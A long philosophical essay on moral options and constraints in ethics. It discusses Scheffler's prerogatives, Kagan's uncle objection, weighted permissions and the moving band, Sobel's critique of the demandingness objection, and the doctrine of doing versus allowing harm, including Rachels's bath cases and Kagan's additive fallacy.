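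Another approach is to hold that the moral reason to help outweighs the others, so that declining is a mistake. Elizabeth Harman, in *Morality Within the Realm of the Morally Permissible* (2015), argues that we should do some acts for purely moral reasons even though morality does not require them. Someone who declines to do one makes a moral mistake but does nothing wrong. This seems true of some cases, such as a person who could easily forgive an old friend, and has every reason to, but refuses. She may be within her rights and still be making a mistake. The view is less convincing as an account of every option, because moderates who think you may spend most of your evenings at home do not usually mean that you make a moral mistake each time.

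Both versions also use one of the two reasons twice, which looks ad hoc, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Without an independent account of why morality should work this way, the extra weighing seems to have been added to produce the right verdicts.

Portmore later tried to show that both giving and keeping can be rational. In books published in 2011 and 2019, he argued that rational principles apply first to sequences of acts, which may be as long as a whole life, and to single acts only as parts of those sequences. He thinks moral and non-moral reasons weigh roughly equally overall, so the most rational lives strike a reasonable balance between altruism and self-interest. You can volunteer at the food bank today and relax tomorrow, or relax today and volunteer tomorrow. If these plans are equally good, each of today's acts belongs to a rational plan, and you may do either.

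Portmore's account explains ordinary options quite well, since people do think about doing their share over time. It handles extreme sacrifice less well. If you die to save two strangers, you cannot restore the balance later, and Portmore accepts that the act is irrational. He thinks he needs to show only that most acts beyond the call of duty are rational. But dying for others is the clearest example of such an act, and a theory of options that has to make an exception for it is incomplete. His account also implies that it is irrational to live a saintly life, giving until one is barely better off than the people one helps.

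Another objection in the Encyclopedia seems weaker. Nearly every charitable act in the saint's life is rational on its own, because at the time she could still have gone on to lead a balanced life, so it is hard to see how her life as a whole could be irrational. But a whole is often irrational even though almost every part of it is rational. A student may take any particular afternoon off without acting irrationally, but he will fail if he takes them all off.

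### A permission with a weight

Perhaps a *permissive factor*, rather than a requiring reason, opposes the standing reason to promote the good. Such a factor tends to make an act permissible but does not tend to make it obligatory. Scheffler's prerogative is one example. Hurka and Shubert developed the idea by treating permissions as having weight, as duties do. A permission to secure two units of good for yourself is stronger than a permission to secure one, because it defeats some duties that the weaker permission does not.

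If your permission to promote a unit of your own good is ten times as strong as your duty to promote a unit of someone else's, you may keep one unit when others would gain up to ten, but not eleven. Scheffler's formula gives the same verdicts with a multiplier of 10. Even an exact cutoff leaves you a choice at every smaller gain, because a permission that defeats a strong duty also defeats a weaker one. You may always give the unit away, since a permission to keep it is not a reason against giving it.

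The next table applies the three methods to the same choices, with exact weights and your own good counting ten times.

| Your choice | Weighing once | Weighing twice (Slote, early Portmore) | Permission with a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 for you or 10 for another | You must keep the 9 | You may do either, but giving is irrational | You may do either |
| 9 for you or 90 for another | You may do either | You may do either | You may do either |
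| 9 for you or 100 for another | You must give | You must give | You must give |

So a coherent account can meet the two demands that Kagan doubted could be met together. It does this by recognising a second kind of moral factor alongside reasons, which doesn't seem a great drawback. "Permitted" and "ought" can each be defined in terms of the other, so there is no obvious reason to think that only one of them can be basic.

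Muñoz makes a further case for permissive factors, which he calls prerogatives. On his view you must do an act only if the reason to do it is greater than the reason and the prerogative, taken together, for any alternative. He applies this to a puzzle that Horton published in 2017. Two people are inside a collapsing building. You can stay outside, lose both arms saving one of them, or lose both arms saving both. Muñoz assigns these weights:

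| | Stay outside | Save one | Save both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Prerogatives | 10 | 0 | 0 |

You don't have to save both people, because the reason to do so has a strength of 10, which is less than the 11 that protects staying outside. But the reason to save just one has a strength of only 5, and you would lose your arms either way, so you may save both or neither, but not just one. Similarly, you need not take the boat out in the rough sea, but if you do, you must not sail past two people to reach one. A moderate who believes in prerogatives can therefore agree with Kagan that the reason to save more people persists even when the sacrifice is too great to be required.

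The surprising result is that saving one person is wrong but staying outside is not, although there is more reason to save one than nobody. Moderates already believe that a wrong act can have a better outcome than a permissible one, as when the surgeon kills his visitor. Here the wrong act also has more reason in its favour, which is harder to accept. Horton's solution was that someone willing to lose his arms may not stay outside. Muñoz replies that when two independent factors determine what is permissible, we should expect such results. If he is right, we cannot rank acts from best to worst and draw a line below which they are wrong.

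A case of Frances Kamm's shows that the prerogative cannot be a fixed quantity attached to an act. You come upon the building on your way to meet a friend at a café, as you promised. You may keep the promise rather than lose your arms saving a life, and you may break it to save a life, but you may not break it to stand around doing nothing. If the promise had a weight of 3 and standing around always had a prerogative of 10, standing around would total 11 and beat the promise, so you could break your word for no reason. Muñoz concludes that one of the factors must be comparative. This most naturally means that the prerogative depends on what you would lose by taking the alternative, so it lets you refuse a rescue that would take your arms but not a walk to the café.

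### The moving band

Ordinary morality also lets people give up a larger good of their own for someone else's smaller one. Suppose you and a friend are sharing a holiday flat, and you would enjoy the better bedroom slightly more than he would. Giving it to him lowers your combined enjoyment, but hardly anyone would call it wrong. Philosophers call this permission agent-sacrificing, in contrast to the agent-favouring permission to prefer your own smaller good.

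Accounts that use only requiring reasons have trouble explaining why you may give up a larger good for yourself to provide a smaller one for someone else. If you can have ten units of good or give another person nine, your reason to promote your own good and your reason to promote everyone's good both support keeping the ten. Portmore and Harman can allow the sacrifice because they take moral reasons to concern only other people, but the claim that your own good never gives you a moral reason is contentious. The permissive account can allow the sacrifice by adding a permission to give your own good somewhat less weight than other people's.

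The two permissions mark the edges of a band within which you may choose either way. Hurka and Shubert called their paper *Permissions To Do Less Than the Best: A Moving Band* because the band shifts with your relationship to the other person. Most people think they have a stronger duty to their own children than to strangers. Suppose you may prefer one unit of your own good to as many as ten for a stranger. If your duty to your child is five times stronger, you may prefer one unit of your own to at most two for your child. The permission to sacrifice also grows. If you may give up at most two units so that a stranger can gain one, you may perhaps give up three or four for your child. These figures come from the Stanford Encyclopedia, converted to a choice about one unit of your own good.

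| The other person | You must keep your unit if they would gain less than | You may do either | You must give it up if they would gain more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger | 1/2 | 1/2 to 10 | 10 |
| Your child | 1/3 or 1/4 | 1/3 or 1/4 to 2 | 2 |

When a duty is five times stronger, the upper limit on favouring oneself falls to a fifth, but the permitted sacrifice does not grow fivefold. If it did, a parent would be permitted to give up ten units so that her child might gain one, which looks like a failure to take her own life seriously. So the permission to sacrifice must have its own weight and limits, which we cannot derive from the permission to favour oneself.

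The threshold at which you must accept a loss for others' benefit may also rise with the size of the loss. You might have to put up with a headache if others would gain more than five times as much as you lose, but have to give up your legs only if they would gain more than twenty or thirty times as much. Some think nobody ever has to accept certain losses, such as being tortured to death.

If the permission to do less than the best grows stronger as a person's total sacrifice grows, someone who faces repeated demands may eventually stop. A fixed ratio of ten to one would never let her stop if she could go on saving lives indefinitely, because if each sacrifice produces more than ten times what she gives up, so does the whole series. The permission may also be weaker for someone who has wrongly refused to help many times before, so that he must now give up one unit to produce nine when another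 person need not. Both effects must have limits. You must still ruin your clothes to save a child no matter how much you have given, and you need not die to save two strangers no matter how little you have given.

### Why would a cost only permit?

The permissive account has more difficulty with prudence. Suppose you miss a concert you would have loved because you could not be bothered to get up, and nobody else is affected. Most of us would call this foolish but not immoral. But if your own good is special only in that you may favour it, your only reason to go was the impartial moral reason to promote anyone's enjoyment. The moderate could add a non-moral reason to look after yourself, but the more weight she gives that reason, the closer she comes to Nagel's result that generosity is a mistake.

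She also has to explain why we have both permissions. Scheffler's rationale, that people care disproportionately about their own projects, supports the permission to favour ourselves. But as Slote objected, it doesn't support the permission to favour others when we lose more than they gain.

The ten-to-one weight for a stranger is an illustration, and nobody has derived it from anything. Helen Frowe has worried that any weight large enough to give plausible verdicts in some cases will give implausible ones in others. Letting the weight vary with the loss reduces the problem, but each adjustment is made to fit our judgements about cases, and Kagan wants to know why those judgements are right. Whether a moderate owes him a deeper justification is disputed.

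Finally, we cannot infer how much a permission weighs against the duty not to kill from how much it weighs against the duty to aid. If it has no weight against the duty not to kill, the moderate needs to explain why a loss to the agent counts against one duty but not the other.

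## If cost excuses not helping, why does it not excuse harming?

Kagan, Frances Kamm and others objected that, on Scheffler's theory, a prerogative generous enough to let you keep $10,000 while a stranger dies would also let you kill your uncle for $10,000. Some critics concluded that options are acceptable only alongside constraints, others that nobody should depart from consequentialism at all. Scheffler replied in *Prerogatives without Restrictions* (1992, revised for the 1994 edition of his book). He argued that the uncle case is weaker than it looks, and he also proposed a prerogative that does not cover harming.

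### What would you lose by not killing your uncle?

Scheffler pointed out that Kagan's two cases are not a matched pair. One victim is a relative and the other a stranger, and one is murdered while the other dies of something unspecified. In a matched pair, you would either kill your uncle for $10,000 or refuse to pay $10,000 to stop someone else from murdering him. It is much less obvious that you may refuse to pay to stop the murder. But Scheffler did not rely on this objection, because he assumed that Kagan could have found a better pair.

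He cared more about Kagan's assumption that equal sums of money are equal costs. Someone who keeps her savings just has the savings, but someone who kills her uncle for a legacy also suffers fear and self-loathing, risks prison and loses people who loved her. Most people would be worse off overall, so they lose nothing by leaving the uncle alive. A prerogative that protects people from losses therefore doesn't permit them to kill him.

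This leaves the nephew who feels no remorse and won't be caught. Scheffler admitted that on his theory such a man might be free to kill, while people with scruples were not. Those scruples may also come from ordinary morality, in which case they might fade if everyone adopted his theory. Scheffler answered that our horror of killing may be natural, and may explain the appeal of ordinary morality rather than result from it. He added that a man without qualms may still be ruining his own life. Both points may be true, but whether the nephew may kill his uncle should not depend on how the nephew's life will go afterwards.

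Scheffler also considered what everyone else would lose. If people routinely killed for gain, the result would resemble Hobbes's war of all against all, which is worse than the miserable world in which people mostly keep their money. But the prerogative compares single acts, and a single murder would not start such a war. Scheffler therefore suggested weighing rules instead. A rule against harming people for one's own ends would deprive each of us of some opportunities, but it would benefit others so much that it might be justified even if we gave our own interests extra weight. He granted that he had not explained how to do this weighing, and that some readers would think the argument supports only a rule of thumb.

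### A prerogative that stops at harm

The other reply was to change the prerogative. Scheffler called his original version a "pure-cost" prerogative, because it depends only on the size of the gains and losses. The "no-harm" version lets you give your own interests extra weight only if you do not harm others in pursuing an outcome that is less than the best. It forbids the nephew to kill, however large the legacy.

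This ban is not a constraint, because it does not apply when harming someone would be best overall. The table compares the two prerogatives with the moderate's view. It assumes a multiplier of at least 2 and a constraint that saving a few lives does not override.

| Act | Pure-cost prerogative | No-harm prerogative | Options with a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let two strangers die to save your own life | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
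| Kill two strangers to save your own life | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Kill one person to stop two other killings | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |

Scheffler outlined a further case, which we can fill in as follows. Three strangers will die unless Edward acts. He can go home, kill a bystander whose organs would save all three, or rescue them himself and lose both his legs. The rescue has the best outcome. Under the no-harm prerogative, Edward may go home or carry out the rescue, but he may not kill the bystander, even though fewer people would die than if he went home. Yet if the rescue were impossible, killing the bystander would be the best available act, and Edward would be free to do it. So whether he may kill depends on whether he could make a sacrifice that he has no duty to make. A moderate avoids this uncomfortable result by forbidding the killing in both situations.

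Scheffler used a version of the no-harm prerogative in his 1977 doctoral dissertation, but later dropped it because he became convinced that it was unstable. His rationale for a prerogative, people's special concern for their own projects, gives no reason to distinguish harming from allowing harm. Any such reason would presumably be that harming is worse, which would also support constraints. Accepting the no-harm version therefore seemed to require accepting constraints, which Scheffler wanted to avoid.

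By 1992 he thought this too quick, because there can be reasons to draw the line at harm that don't imply harming is worse in general. One candidate is the argument about rules. Another is that prohibitions on harming are easier to teach, internalise and obey than requirements to prevent harm, and fit our ordinary idea of what a person is responsible for. A morality that permits some acts that are less than the best has to draw a boundary somewhere, and these are reasons to draw it at harm, though not reasons to forbid a killing that would save more lives.

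Scheffler is right that this position is consistent, which is all he claimed to show. But the rationale is thin. The ease of teaching a rule is a good reason to teach it, but it doesn't explain what the nephew does wrong to his uncle. Scheffler acknowledged that some readers would find neither reason persuasive, and said that for them the question of why the prerogative should stop at harm remains open. He would not appeal to intuition to settle it, because intuition favours constraints just as strongly and he had refused to accept constraints on that basis.

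A moderate cannot adopt the no-harm prerogative as it stands, because it allows the surgeon to kill his healthy visitor to save five patients. The moderate needs a full constraint against harming, and must then decide whether a loss to the agent ever counts against that constraint.

### Does a constraint give way to cost?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three positions on this question. One is that costs to the agent weigh against every duty in the same way, but the duty not to kill is much stronger than the duty to aid. On this view, that is why you may refuse to save a stranger if it would mean losing your legs, but may not kill a stranger to save your legs.

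The Encyclopedia illustrates this with a numerical example. Suppose you may intentionally kill an innocent person only if that will save at least 100 lives, and that your permission to save your own life is as strong as your duty to save ten strangers. If killing would save only you, your permission is far too weak to justify it, and you have to die. If it would save 90 people, including you, those lives have a weight of 90, because your life counts impartially the same as anyone else's. Your permission adds another 10, which makes 100, so you may kill. A passer-by whose own life is not in danger could save the same 90 people by the same killing, but his total is only 90, so he may not.

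This view treats all duties consistently, but the weights needed to protect options may be large enough to override constraints. In the uncle case, you needed a multiplier of 500 to keep $10,000 while a stranger died. If the same multiplier applies to your own life, you are permitted to save yourself rather than 500 strangers. Your permission then has a weight of 500, which exceeds the constraint's weight of 100, so you are also permitted to kill an innocent person to survive.

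The moderate could raise the constraint above 500, but it would then forbid killing one person to save 400, which she may not want. She could make the multiplier smaller for greater losses, but philosophers who let it vary usually make it larger. The problem is worse for anyone who thinks that no one has to accept being tortured to death, however many people it would save. On that view, such a loss has unlimited weight against the duty to aid. If it had the same weight against constraints, you could kill any number of innocent people to escape it.

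Other philosophers, including Judith Thomson, Victor Tadros and Helen Frowe, hold that costs to the agent have no weight against duties such as the duty not to kill. On this view, killing may be permissible if it saves enough people, but it makes no difference whether the killer is one of them. This matches a common reaction to the sum above, that there is something grotesque about a killer who counts himself eleven times. It also fits Ross's theory easily, since Ross recognised no permission to favour oneself and so had nothing to weigh against the constraint. A moderate who defends options by appeal to cost will find it harder to justify, because she now faces Kagan's challenge to Scheffler. She must explain why losing your legs is bad enough to release you from saving a life but counts for nothing when you could keep them by killing someone.

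The remaining position is that costs weigh against some constraints but not others. Jonathan Quong and Frances Kamm defend versions of it, partly because of cases like the following. Someone has thrown a man off a cliff, and he will crush you unless you vaporise him with a ray gun. Many people think you may. Thomson argued that the falling man has lost his right not to be killed, but this is hard to believe, since he did not choose to fall. If he still has the right, your permission to care especially about your own life must outweigh it. Two other common judgements support this second explanation, that the falling man may shoot back to save himself and that a third party may not take either side. If he had lost his right, it would be hard to see why a third party could not help you.

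Some people extend the permission to runaway trolleys. If a trolley is about to hit you, they think you may turn it onto a track where it will kill a bystander, or destroy it with a bomb that will also kill him, but not throw him in front of it. The difference seems to be that his death is a means if you throw him and a side effect in the other cases. This distinction does not fit the case of the falling man, whose death you do intend as a means, as the Encyclopedia points out.

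If saving your own life can justify turning a trolley on one bystander, the defender must also say whether it can justify turning it on two. If it can, you may kill two people to save one, which even consequentialism forbids. If it can't, the view is consistent as long as the constraint grows stronger with each victim, but the defender must then explain how strong it is against killing one. Kagan's challenge is therefore harder for this position to meet than for the others, since the moderate has to explain why cost matters for some constraints and not others, as well as why it matters for aid.

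### How does cost justify anything?

A moderate could answer Kagan by explaining why cost justifies options, if the explanation applied only to aid. Kagan looked for an explanation in *The Appeal to Cost*, a chapter of his 1989 book. He thought the most promising one began with the nature of the personal point of view and added that morality must adequately reflect what people are like. On the face of it, this doesn't help with the uncle case, because the nephew cares disproportionately about his own projects whether he would have to give them up to help a stranger or to spare his uncle.

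In 1994 the journal *Ethics* published an exchange on Kagan's book. Michael Bratman wrote about the appeal to cost and Jeremy Waldron about moral requirements, and Kagan replied to both, standing by his conclusion. Waldron's paper, *Kagan on Requirements: Mill on Sanctions*, focuses on what we are doing when we call an act required, rather than on the size of the cost. John Stuart Mill held that we call an act wrong only if we think the person ought to be punished for it, by law, public opinion or his own conscience.

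A moderate could use Mill's account to distinguish killing the uncle from failing to save the stranger. Punishing everyone who fails to give away all they can spare would make almost everybody guilty almost all the time, and would probably achieve little. Punishing people who murder their relatives for money is plainly worthwhile. On this account, then, killing the uncle is wrong and keeping the $10,000 is not, even though the nephew and the person who keeps the money each end up $10,000 better off.

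Mill's account is an attractive way to distinguish the two cases, but it gives the moderate less than she needs. If punishment is justified by its effects, the account offers no obvious reason to condemn someone who kills one person to prevent two killings, so it does not provide a constraint. An extremist can also accept Mill's view of punishment and still hold that the saver does wrong by keeping the money, though nobody should blame him for it. We often think it best not to blame people for things they should not have done. To resist this, the moderate has to insist that an act nobody should be blamed for cannot be wrong, and her options would then rest on that claim instead of on cost.

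### Joe's kidney

David Sobel argued in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* (2007) that a complaint about cost cannot be a basic objection to consequentialism. In his example, Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of them. Consequentialism requires Joe to give it to her, and many people object that this asks too much of him. But if Joe is free to refuse, Sally loses her life, which is a bigger loss than a kidney. Sobel asks why we don't say that a morality that lets Joe refuse is too demanding on Sally.

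According to Sobel, requiring Joe to give up his kidney seems too demanding only if we already believe that the costs a theory requires people to bear matter more than the costs it permits to befall them. That belief is itself a departure from consequentialism, and the complaint about Joe's kidney does not support it. Sobel concluded that we should reject consequentialism on other grounds or not at all. He credited Kagan and Liam Murphy with the parallel argument that people who think it excessive to make Joe give up his kidney see nothing excessive in forbidding Sally to kidnap him and take it, although she will die if she obeys. He also thought that Scheffler's 1992 reply made interesting points but could not rebut Kagan's general criticism.

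One might try to avoid the problem by considering whole lives instead of single sacrifices, since consequentialism asks for sacrifices so often. Sobel answered that if everybody complied with consequentialism, people would on average do at least as well over a lifetime as under any rival theory, because no rival produces more good. Those who say it is too costly are still counting what people must give up and ignoring what others would lose without their help. Sobel continues to accept this argument in *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, and says that the objection must explain which costs count as especially demanding.

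According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sobel's argument implies that the complaint that consequentialism demands too much merely repeats the complaint that it permits too much, since both rely on the distinction between doing and allowing. The Encyclopedia replies that the two complaints are separate. A duty not to kill an innocent person even to save your own life is demanding, although it requires you only to allow your own death. A cost is relevant because it falls on the person who has the duty, whether she would cause it or allow it. Joe has the duty, so the cost to him is what counts. Ross's theory is evidence that the complaints are different, because it demands too much but does not permit too much.

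The reply succeeds against the claim that the two complaints are the same. It is less effective against Sobel's own conclusion, because a consequentialist has no reason to treat the duty-bearer's losses as special. The moderate can accept this. She needs to explain why a person may favour herself when deciding what to do, but she need not claim that the size of the cost explains it.

Kyle York argues in *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness* (2024) that no fixed level of cost releases people from moral requirements. In York's example, villagers agree to take turns on watch at night. Whoever sees attackers must blow a horn, which will warn the village but also draw the attackers to the person blowing it. If they come on your night, you may well die, but you can't plead that blowing the horn is too costly, because you slept safely while others kept watch. A successful complaint about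 cost has to compare the cost with the reasons for bearing it.

This way of putting it suits the moderate. Giving up a legacy rather than killing one's uncle is not too much to ask, because the reason not to kill him is very strong, while giving up the same sum to save a stranger may be too much, because the reason to save him is weaker. But one life is at stake in each case, so the reasons can differ in this way only if killing is harder to justify than letting die. Joe may not need the distinction between doing and allowing to justify keeping his own kidney, but the moderate needs it, or something like it, to explain why Joe must not take someone else's.

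### Which half depends on the other?

Scheffler's no-harm prerogative shows that the usual conclusion from the uncle case, that options need constraints, is slightly too strong. Options need some restriction on harming people for one's own advantage, but that restriction could still permit harming whenever it would be best overall. The uncle case therefore doesn't prove that the surgeon must spare his visitor.

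A moral theory can include constraints without including options. Nothing like the uncle problem arises for Ross, because his theory never lets an agent give extra weight to her own interests. His theory may be too demanding, but its constraints are as secure as they would be in any other theory.

A moderate might argue that if there is a good rationale for options, and options are unacceptable without constraints, then perhaps this dependence is the rationale for constraints. Scheffler found this argument "not altogether unappealing", but he thought it mostly restated how counterintuitive options would be without constraints, which nobody had doubted. It also does not resolve the paradox, because needing a ban on killing to make options tolerable does not explain why it is wrong to kill one person to prevent two killings.

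Options are therefore more vulnerable to Kagan's attack than constraints. A moderate who gives up her options can keep all her constraints, as Ross did, but one who gives up her constraints cannot keep her options unchanged. She has to let the surgeon operate and accept Scheffler's no-harm prerogative, whose rationale even he thought some would find unpersuasive.

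## Is doing harm worse than allowing it when all else is equal?

The moderate's answer to the uncle case depends on a principle that philosophers call the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing. It holds that people need a stronger justification for doing harm than for merely allowing it. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* (Woollard 2024) surveys attempts to distinguish doing from allowing.

Most actual killings seem much worse than most failures to save a life. But murderers usually have worse motives than people who don't give to charity, and it is usually easier not to kill someone than to rescue someone. To find out whether killing is worse in itself, philosophers compare a case of doing harm with a case of allowing it, where the motive, the outcome and the difficulty of avoiding the harm are the same.

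### Two cousins in the bath

James Rachels (1975) described the best-known matched pair of cases in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*. Smith will inherit a large sum if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the child in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones also stands to inherit if his cousin dies. He goes into the bathroom to drown him, but sees the child slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water. The child drowns while Jones watches, ready to push his head back under if necessary.

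Rachels thought Jones behaved no better than Smith. If letting die were less bad in itself than killing, Jones could at least partly defend himself by saying that he only let the child die. Rachels called that defence "a grotesque perversion of moral reasoning".

Rachels was writing for doctors. In 1973 the American Medical Association had condemned mercy killing while allowing doctors to stop extraordinary treatment of patients close to death. Rachels imagined a man with throat cancer, in pain that drugs no longer relieve, who asks his doctor to end it. If the doctor stops treatment, the man may suffer for longer than if the doctor gives him a lethal injection, yet the policy permits only the slower death. Rachels thought people accept this partly because they believe killing is worse in itself than letting someone die. He thought they believe this because newspapers report murders for gain,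 while almost the only people they hear of letting someone die are humane doctors.

Rachels inferred from the bath case that the difference between killing and letting die never matters in itself. When a killing is worse, something else makes it worse, such as the killer's motive. If he is right, the moderate has to find some other difference between killing the uncle and letting a stranger die.

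Several philosophers have questioned the Smith and Jones cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Scott Hill objected in 2018 that Jones could choose between killing and letting die, whereas Smith could not merely let his cousin die. Hill added a third man, who finds his cousin already drowning and kills him anyway. Hill thinks this man behaves worse than Smith or Jones, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. But if the third man seems worse, it may be because killing a child who is about to drown suggests a taste for killing, which would be a different motive from theirs.

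Frances Kamm proposed another test in 2007. Suppose killing the man responsible would bring the child back to life. Kamm thinks we may kill Smith to revive the child, but not Jones. If she is right, the cases differ morally even if the two men are equally wicked.

Warren Quinn's 1989 reply helps the moderate most, because it addresses her actual claim, that doing harm is harder to *justify* than allowing it. Neither Smith nor Jones has any justification. Quinn compared two rights. Your right to keep the police out of your house is easier to override than your right to keep other citizens out, but police who break in without justification behave at least as badly as a neighbour who does. Quinn thought that blame depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how hard the right is to override. In the same way, killing might need a much stronger justification than letting die, even though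 the two are equally bad when unjustified. A fair test of the moderate's claim would therefore compare people who have some possible justification for what they do.

### The additive fallacy

Suppose you are driving to hospital and will lose both legs unless you get there within the hour. A stranger is bleeding to death beside the road, and if you stop to help him, you will be too late. Suppose instead that a stranger is lying unconscious across the road, and you can reach the hospital in time only by driving over him, which will kill him. In both cases you want only to save your legs, you will lose them if you stop, and a stranger will die if you don't. Most people think you may drive past the first stranger but not over the second.

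If one matched pair settles the matter for every case, this pair shows that killing is always worse than letting die, and Rachels's pair shows that it never is. Kagan's *The additive fallacy* (1988) made this kind of objection to Rachels's inference, although Kagan would have welcomed the conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that the inference depends on the Additive Assumption, on which each moral factor makes a separate positive or negative contribution and the moral status of an act is their sum. Changing from allowing to doing must then change the total by the same amount in every case, so if it makes no difference in Rachels's bath cases, it makes no difference anywhere. Kagan asked why the factors should be added, rather than multiplied or combined in some other way.

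To compare two such rules, let a higher number mean a worse act, and let a death count 100. If avoiding the death would have meant losing your legs, your excuse is worth 90. Jones's excuse is worth 0, since he cannot plead that saving the child would have lost him the money he hoped to gain from the child's death. Both rules subtract the excuse from 100. The additive rule then adds 50 if the agent did the harm. The multiplicative rule instead multiplies the excuse before subtracting it, by 1 if the agent allowed the harm and by 0.1 if the agent did it.

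| | Additive rule | Multiplicative rule |
|---|---|---|
| Jones lets the child drown | 100 − 0 = 100 | 100 − (0 × 1) = 100 |
| Smith drowns the child | 100 − 0 + 50 = 150 | 100 − (0 × 0.1) = 100 |
| You drive past the stranger | 100 − 90 = 10 | 100 − (90 × 1) = 10 |
| You drive over the stranger | 100 − 90 + 50 = 60 | 100 − (90 × 0.1) = 91 |

The additive rule cannot fit both pairs of judgements. To make Smith and Jones equal, we would have to reduce the 50 to 0, and then driving over a man would be no worse than driving past him. The multiplicative rule makes Smith and Jones equal and still makes driving over the man much worse than driving past him. The figures are invented, though, and the 0.1 restates the moderate's view that cost hardly ever excuses killing but does not justify that view.

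Kagan's point also blocks arguments in favour of the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Finding one pair of cases in which killing is clearly worse than letting die does not show that it is worse in every pair. But this does less damage to the moderate than to Rachels. Rachels needs the distinction never to matter in itself, so one well-matched pair in which it matters is enough to refute him, whereas the moderate needs it to matter only in the cases where she relies on it.

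Kamm compares killing with letting die in a case where neither choice involves a loss to the agent. A trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto another track, where it will kill five others. Five people die either way, so if killing were no worse than letting die, she could do either. Yet it seems clear that she must not turn the trolley. Many philosophers think she may turn a trolley away from five people towards one, and Derek Parfit argued from such cases that it does not matter whom a threat is already heading for. Kamm replies that if she may turn it towards the one, she may do so despite the difference between killing and letting die, not because there is no difference.

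Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, thinks the mistake in arguments like Rachels's is narrower than Kagan supposed. Kant held that happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if he is vicious. This seems incompatible with adding values, since happiness would have to have the same value in both people. But Brown shows that this way of adding is absurd. "He is happy and he is happy" means the same as "he is happy", so if we simply add the values of the two halves, the value of his being happy is twice itself, which is possible only if it is zero. The error is to count overlapping parts twice. If we count each part once, we can write almost any set of verdicts about whole cases as sums. For example, we could treat "doing harm with an excuse worth 90" as a separate factor worth 81 points. The driver who runs over the stranger then scores 100 −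 90 + 81 = 91, as before. So Rachels's inference needs the assumption that doing harm makes the same contribution whatever it is combined with, which is harder to believe than the claim that moral factors add up.

### Mattering in some cases and not others

According to *Deontology*, doing harm may matter in itself without mattering everywhere, because a factor's importance can depend on a condition without coming from that condition. For example, a joke is funny only to people who know the language, but knowing the language is not what makes it funny. Ross apparently thought that a fundamental factor must always count in the same direction, because it does not get its importance from anything else. The fact that today is Tuesday is not fundamental, because if it matters when you promised to do something on Tuesday, it does so only because of the promise.

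Kamm generalises the point in her Principle of Contextual Interaction, which holds that a property's effect can vary with context. Rachels's cancer patient is a plausible example. Many people who would never drive over the man in the road think that a doctor who gives this patient a lethal injection does nothing worse than a doctor who stops his treatment. The obvious explanation is that the patient, unlike the man in the road, has asked to die. Asscher's *The Moral Distinction Between Killing and Letting Die in Medical Cases* (2008) also holds that the distinction matters in some medical cases but not in others, and offers a single account meant to explain both.

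Kamm also thinks that matched pairs can be too closely matched. She identifies two essential features of letting die that can make it more acceptable than killing: the victim loses only life that he would have had with the agent's help, and saving him would mean interfering with the agent. Some killings have these features too. If a stranger's kidneys have failed and he is alive only because a machine passes his blood through your body, perhaps you may disconnect him and let him die. If the machine has jammed and the only way to free yourself will kill him instantly, freeing yourself is a killing. But he loses only the life he was getting from you, so Kamm considers it morally equivalent to letting him die.

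Someone looking for a killing that closely resembles a letting die might choose this one, find no moral difference and conclude that killing is no worse in itself. But the comparison would remove the difference it was meant to test. Rachels did not make this mistake, since Smith's cousin loses a life that did not depend on Smith, while Jones's cousin loses only the life that Jones could have given him by helping. Kamm thinks this difference remains even though the two men seem equally bad, and that her question about bringing the child back to life reveals it.

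The moderate can agree that Jones is as bad as Smith, and that some killings are no worse than letting die, without accepting that the nephew may kill his rich uncle. This helps defend her view, but if she can say that the distinction doesn't matter whenever a case is awkward for her, no case can count against her. She needs a principle for deciding in advance where it matters. Kamm's two features are a good start, because we can use them to predict which killings will seem excusable. They also suggest that killing is usually worse because it usually lacks them, and not simply because it is killing. The moderate can accept that, but she must then explain why the features matter.

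### Where does the line fall?

In *The Limits of Morality*, Kagan asked defenders of the distinction between doing and allowing harm to say what it is, which is surprisingly hard. One natural answer is that people who do harm cause it, while people who allow it do not. But if your houseplants die because you never watered them, you in some sense caused their deaths.

Another natural answer is to compare what happened with what would have happened without you. A man whose head you hold under water would have lived if you had never existed, whereas a man you merely fail to save would have drowned anyway. Philosophers have tried several versions of this test, and each fails in some cases.

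| You merely allow an outcome if it would still have happened had you... | Problem case |
|---|---|
| never existed | A king refuses food to his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance and starves. Without the king, the brother would have had the throne. The test implies that the king kills him. (Kagan) |
| not been there | Franz, an SS officer, tortures a prisoner to death. Had he been at home with a sore throat, Hans would have done exactly the same. The test implies that Franz only allows the death. (Frances Howard-Snyder) |
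| been unable to act | Henry holds back a spasm that would make his hand hit an alarm button. The test implies that he keeps the alarm silent, when he seems merely to refrain from setting it off. (Jonathan Bennett) |
| not reacted as you did | You watch Maude drown. Had you not refused to save her, she would have lived. The test implies that you kill her, and it makes every allowing a doing. (Kagan) |

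On Bennett's own test, you do harm if most of the ways you could have behaved would not have led to it. Pouring salt on a slug counts as doing harm, because almost anything else you could have done would have spared it. Leaving it in the path of a car counts as allowing harm, because almost anything you could have done would have left it there. But suppose a motion detector will set off a bomb and kill Bill if you move at all. Most of the things you could do would kill him, so Bennett's test implies that if you wave your arm, you merely allow his death. Bennett also thought his distinction had no moral importance in itself, because it hardly matters how many other ways there were of producing the same result. He and Kagan argued that no account of the distinction both fits our judgements about cases and explains why it should matter morally.

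Switching off a respirator is particularly hard to classify as doing or allowing harm. Suppose a doctor has put a patient on a respirator, and then five more patients arrive who will die without it. If the doctor unplugs the first patient to save the five, she seems to let him die. But if the patient's enemy sneaks in and pulls the same plug, the enemy seems to kill him.

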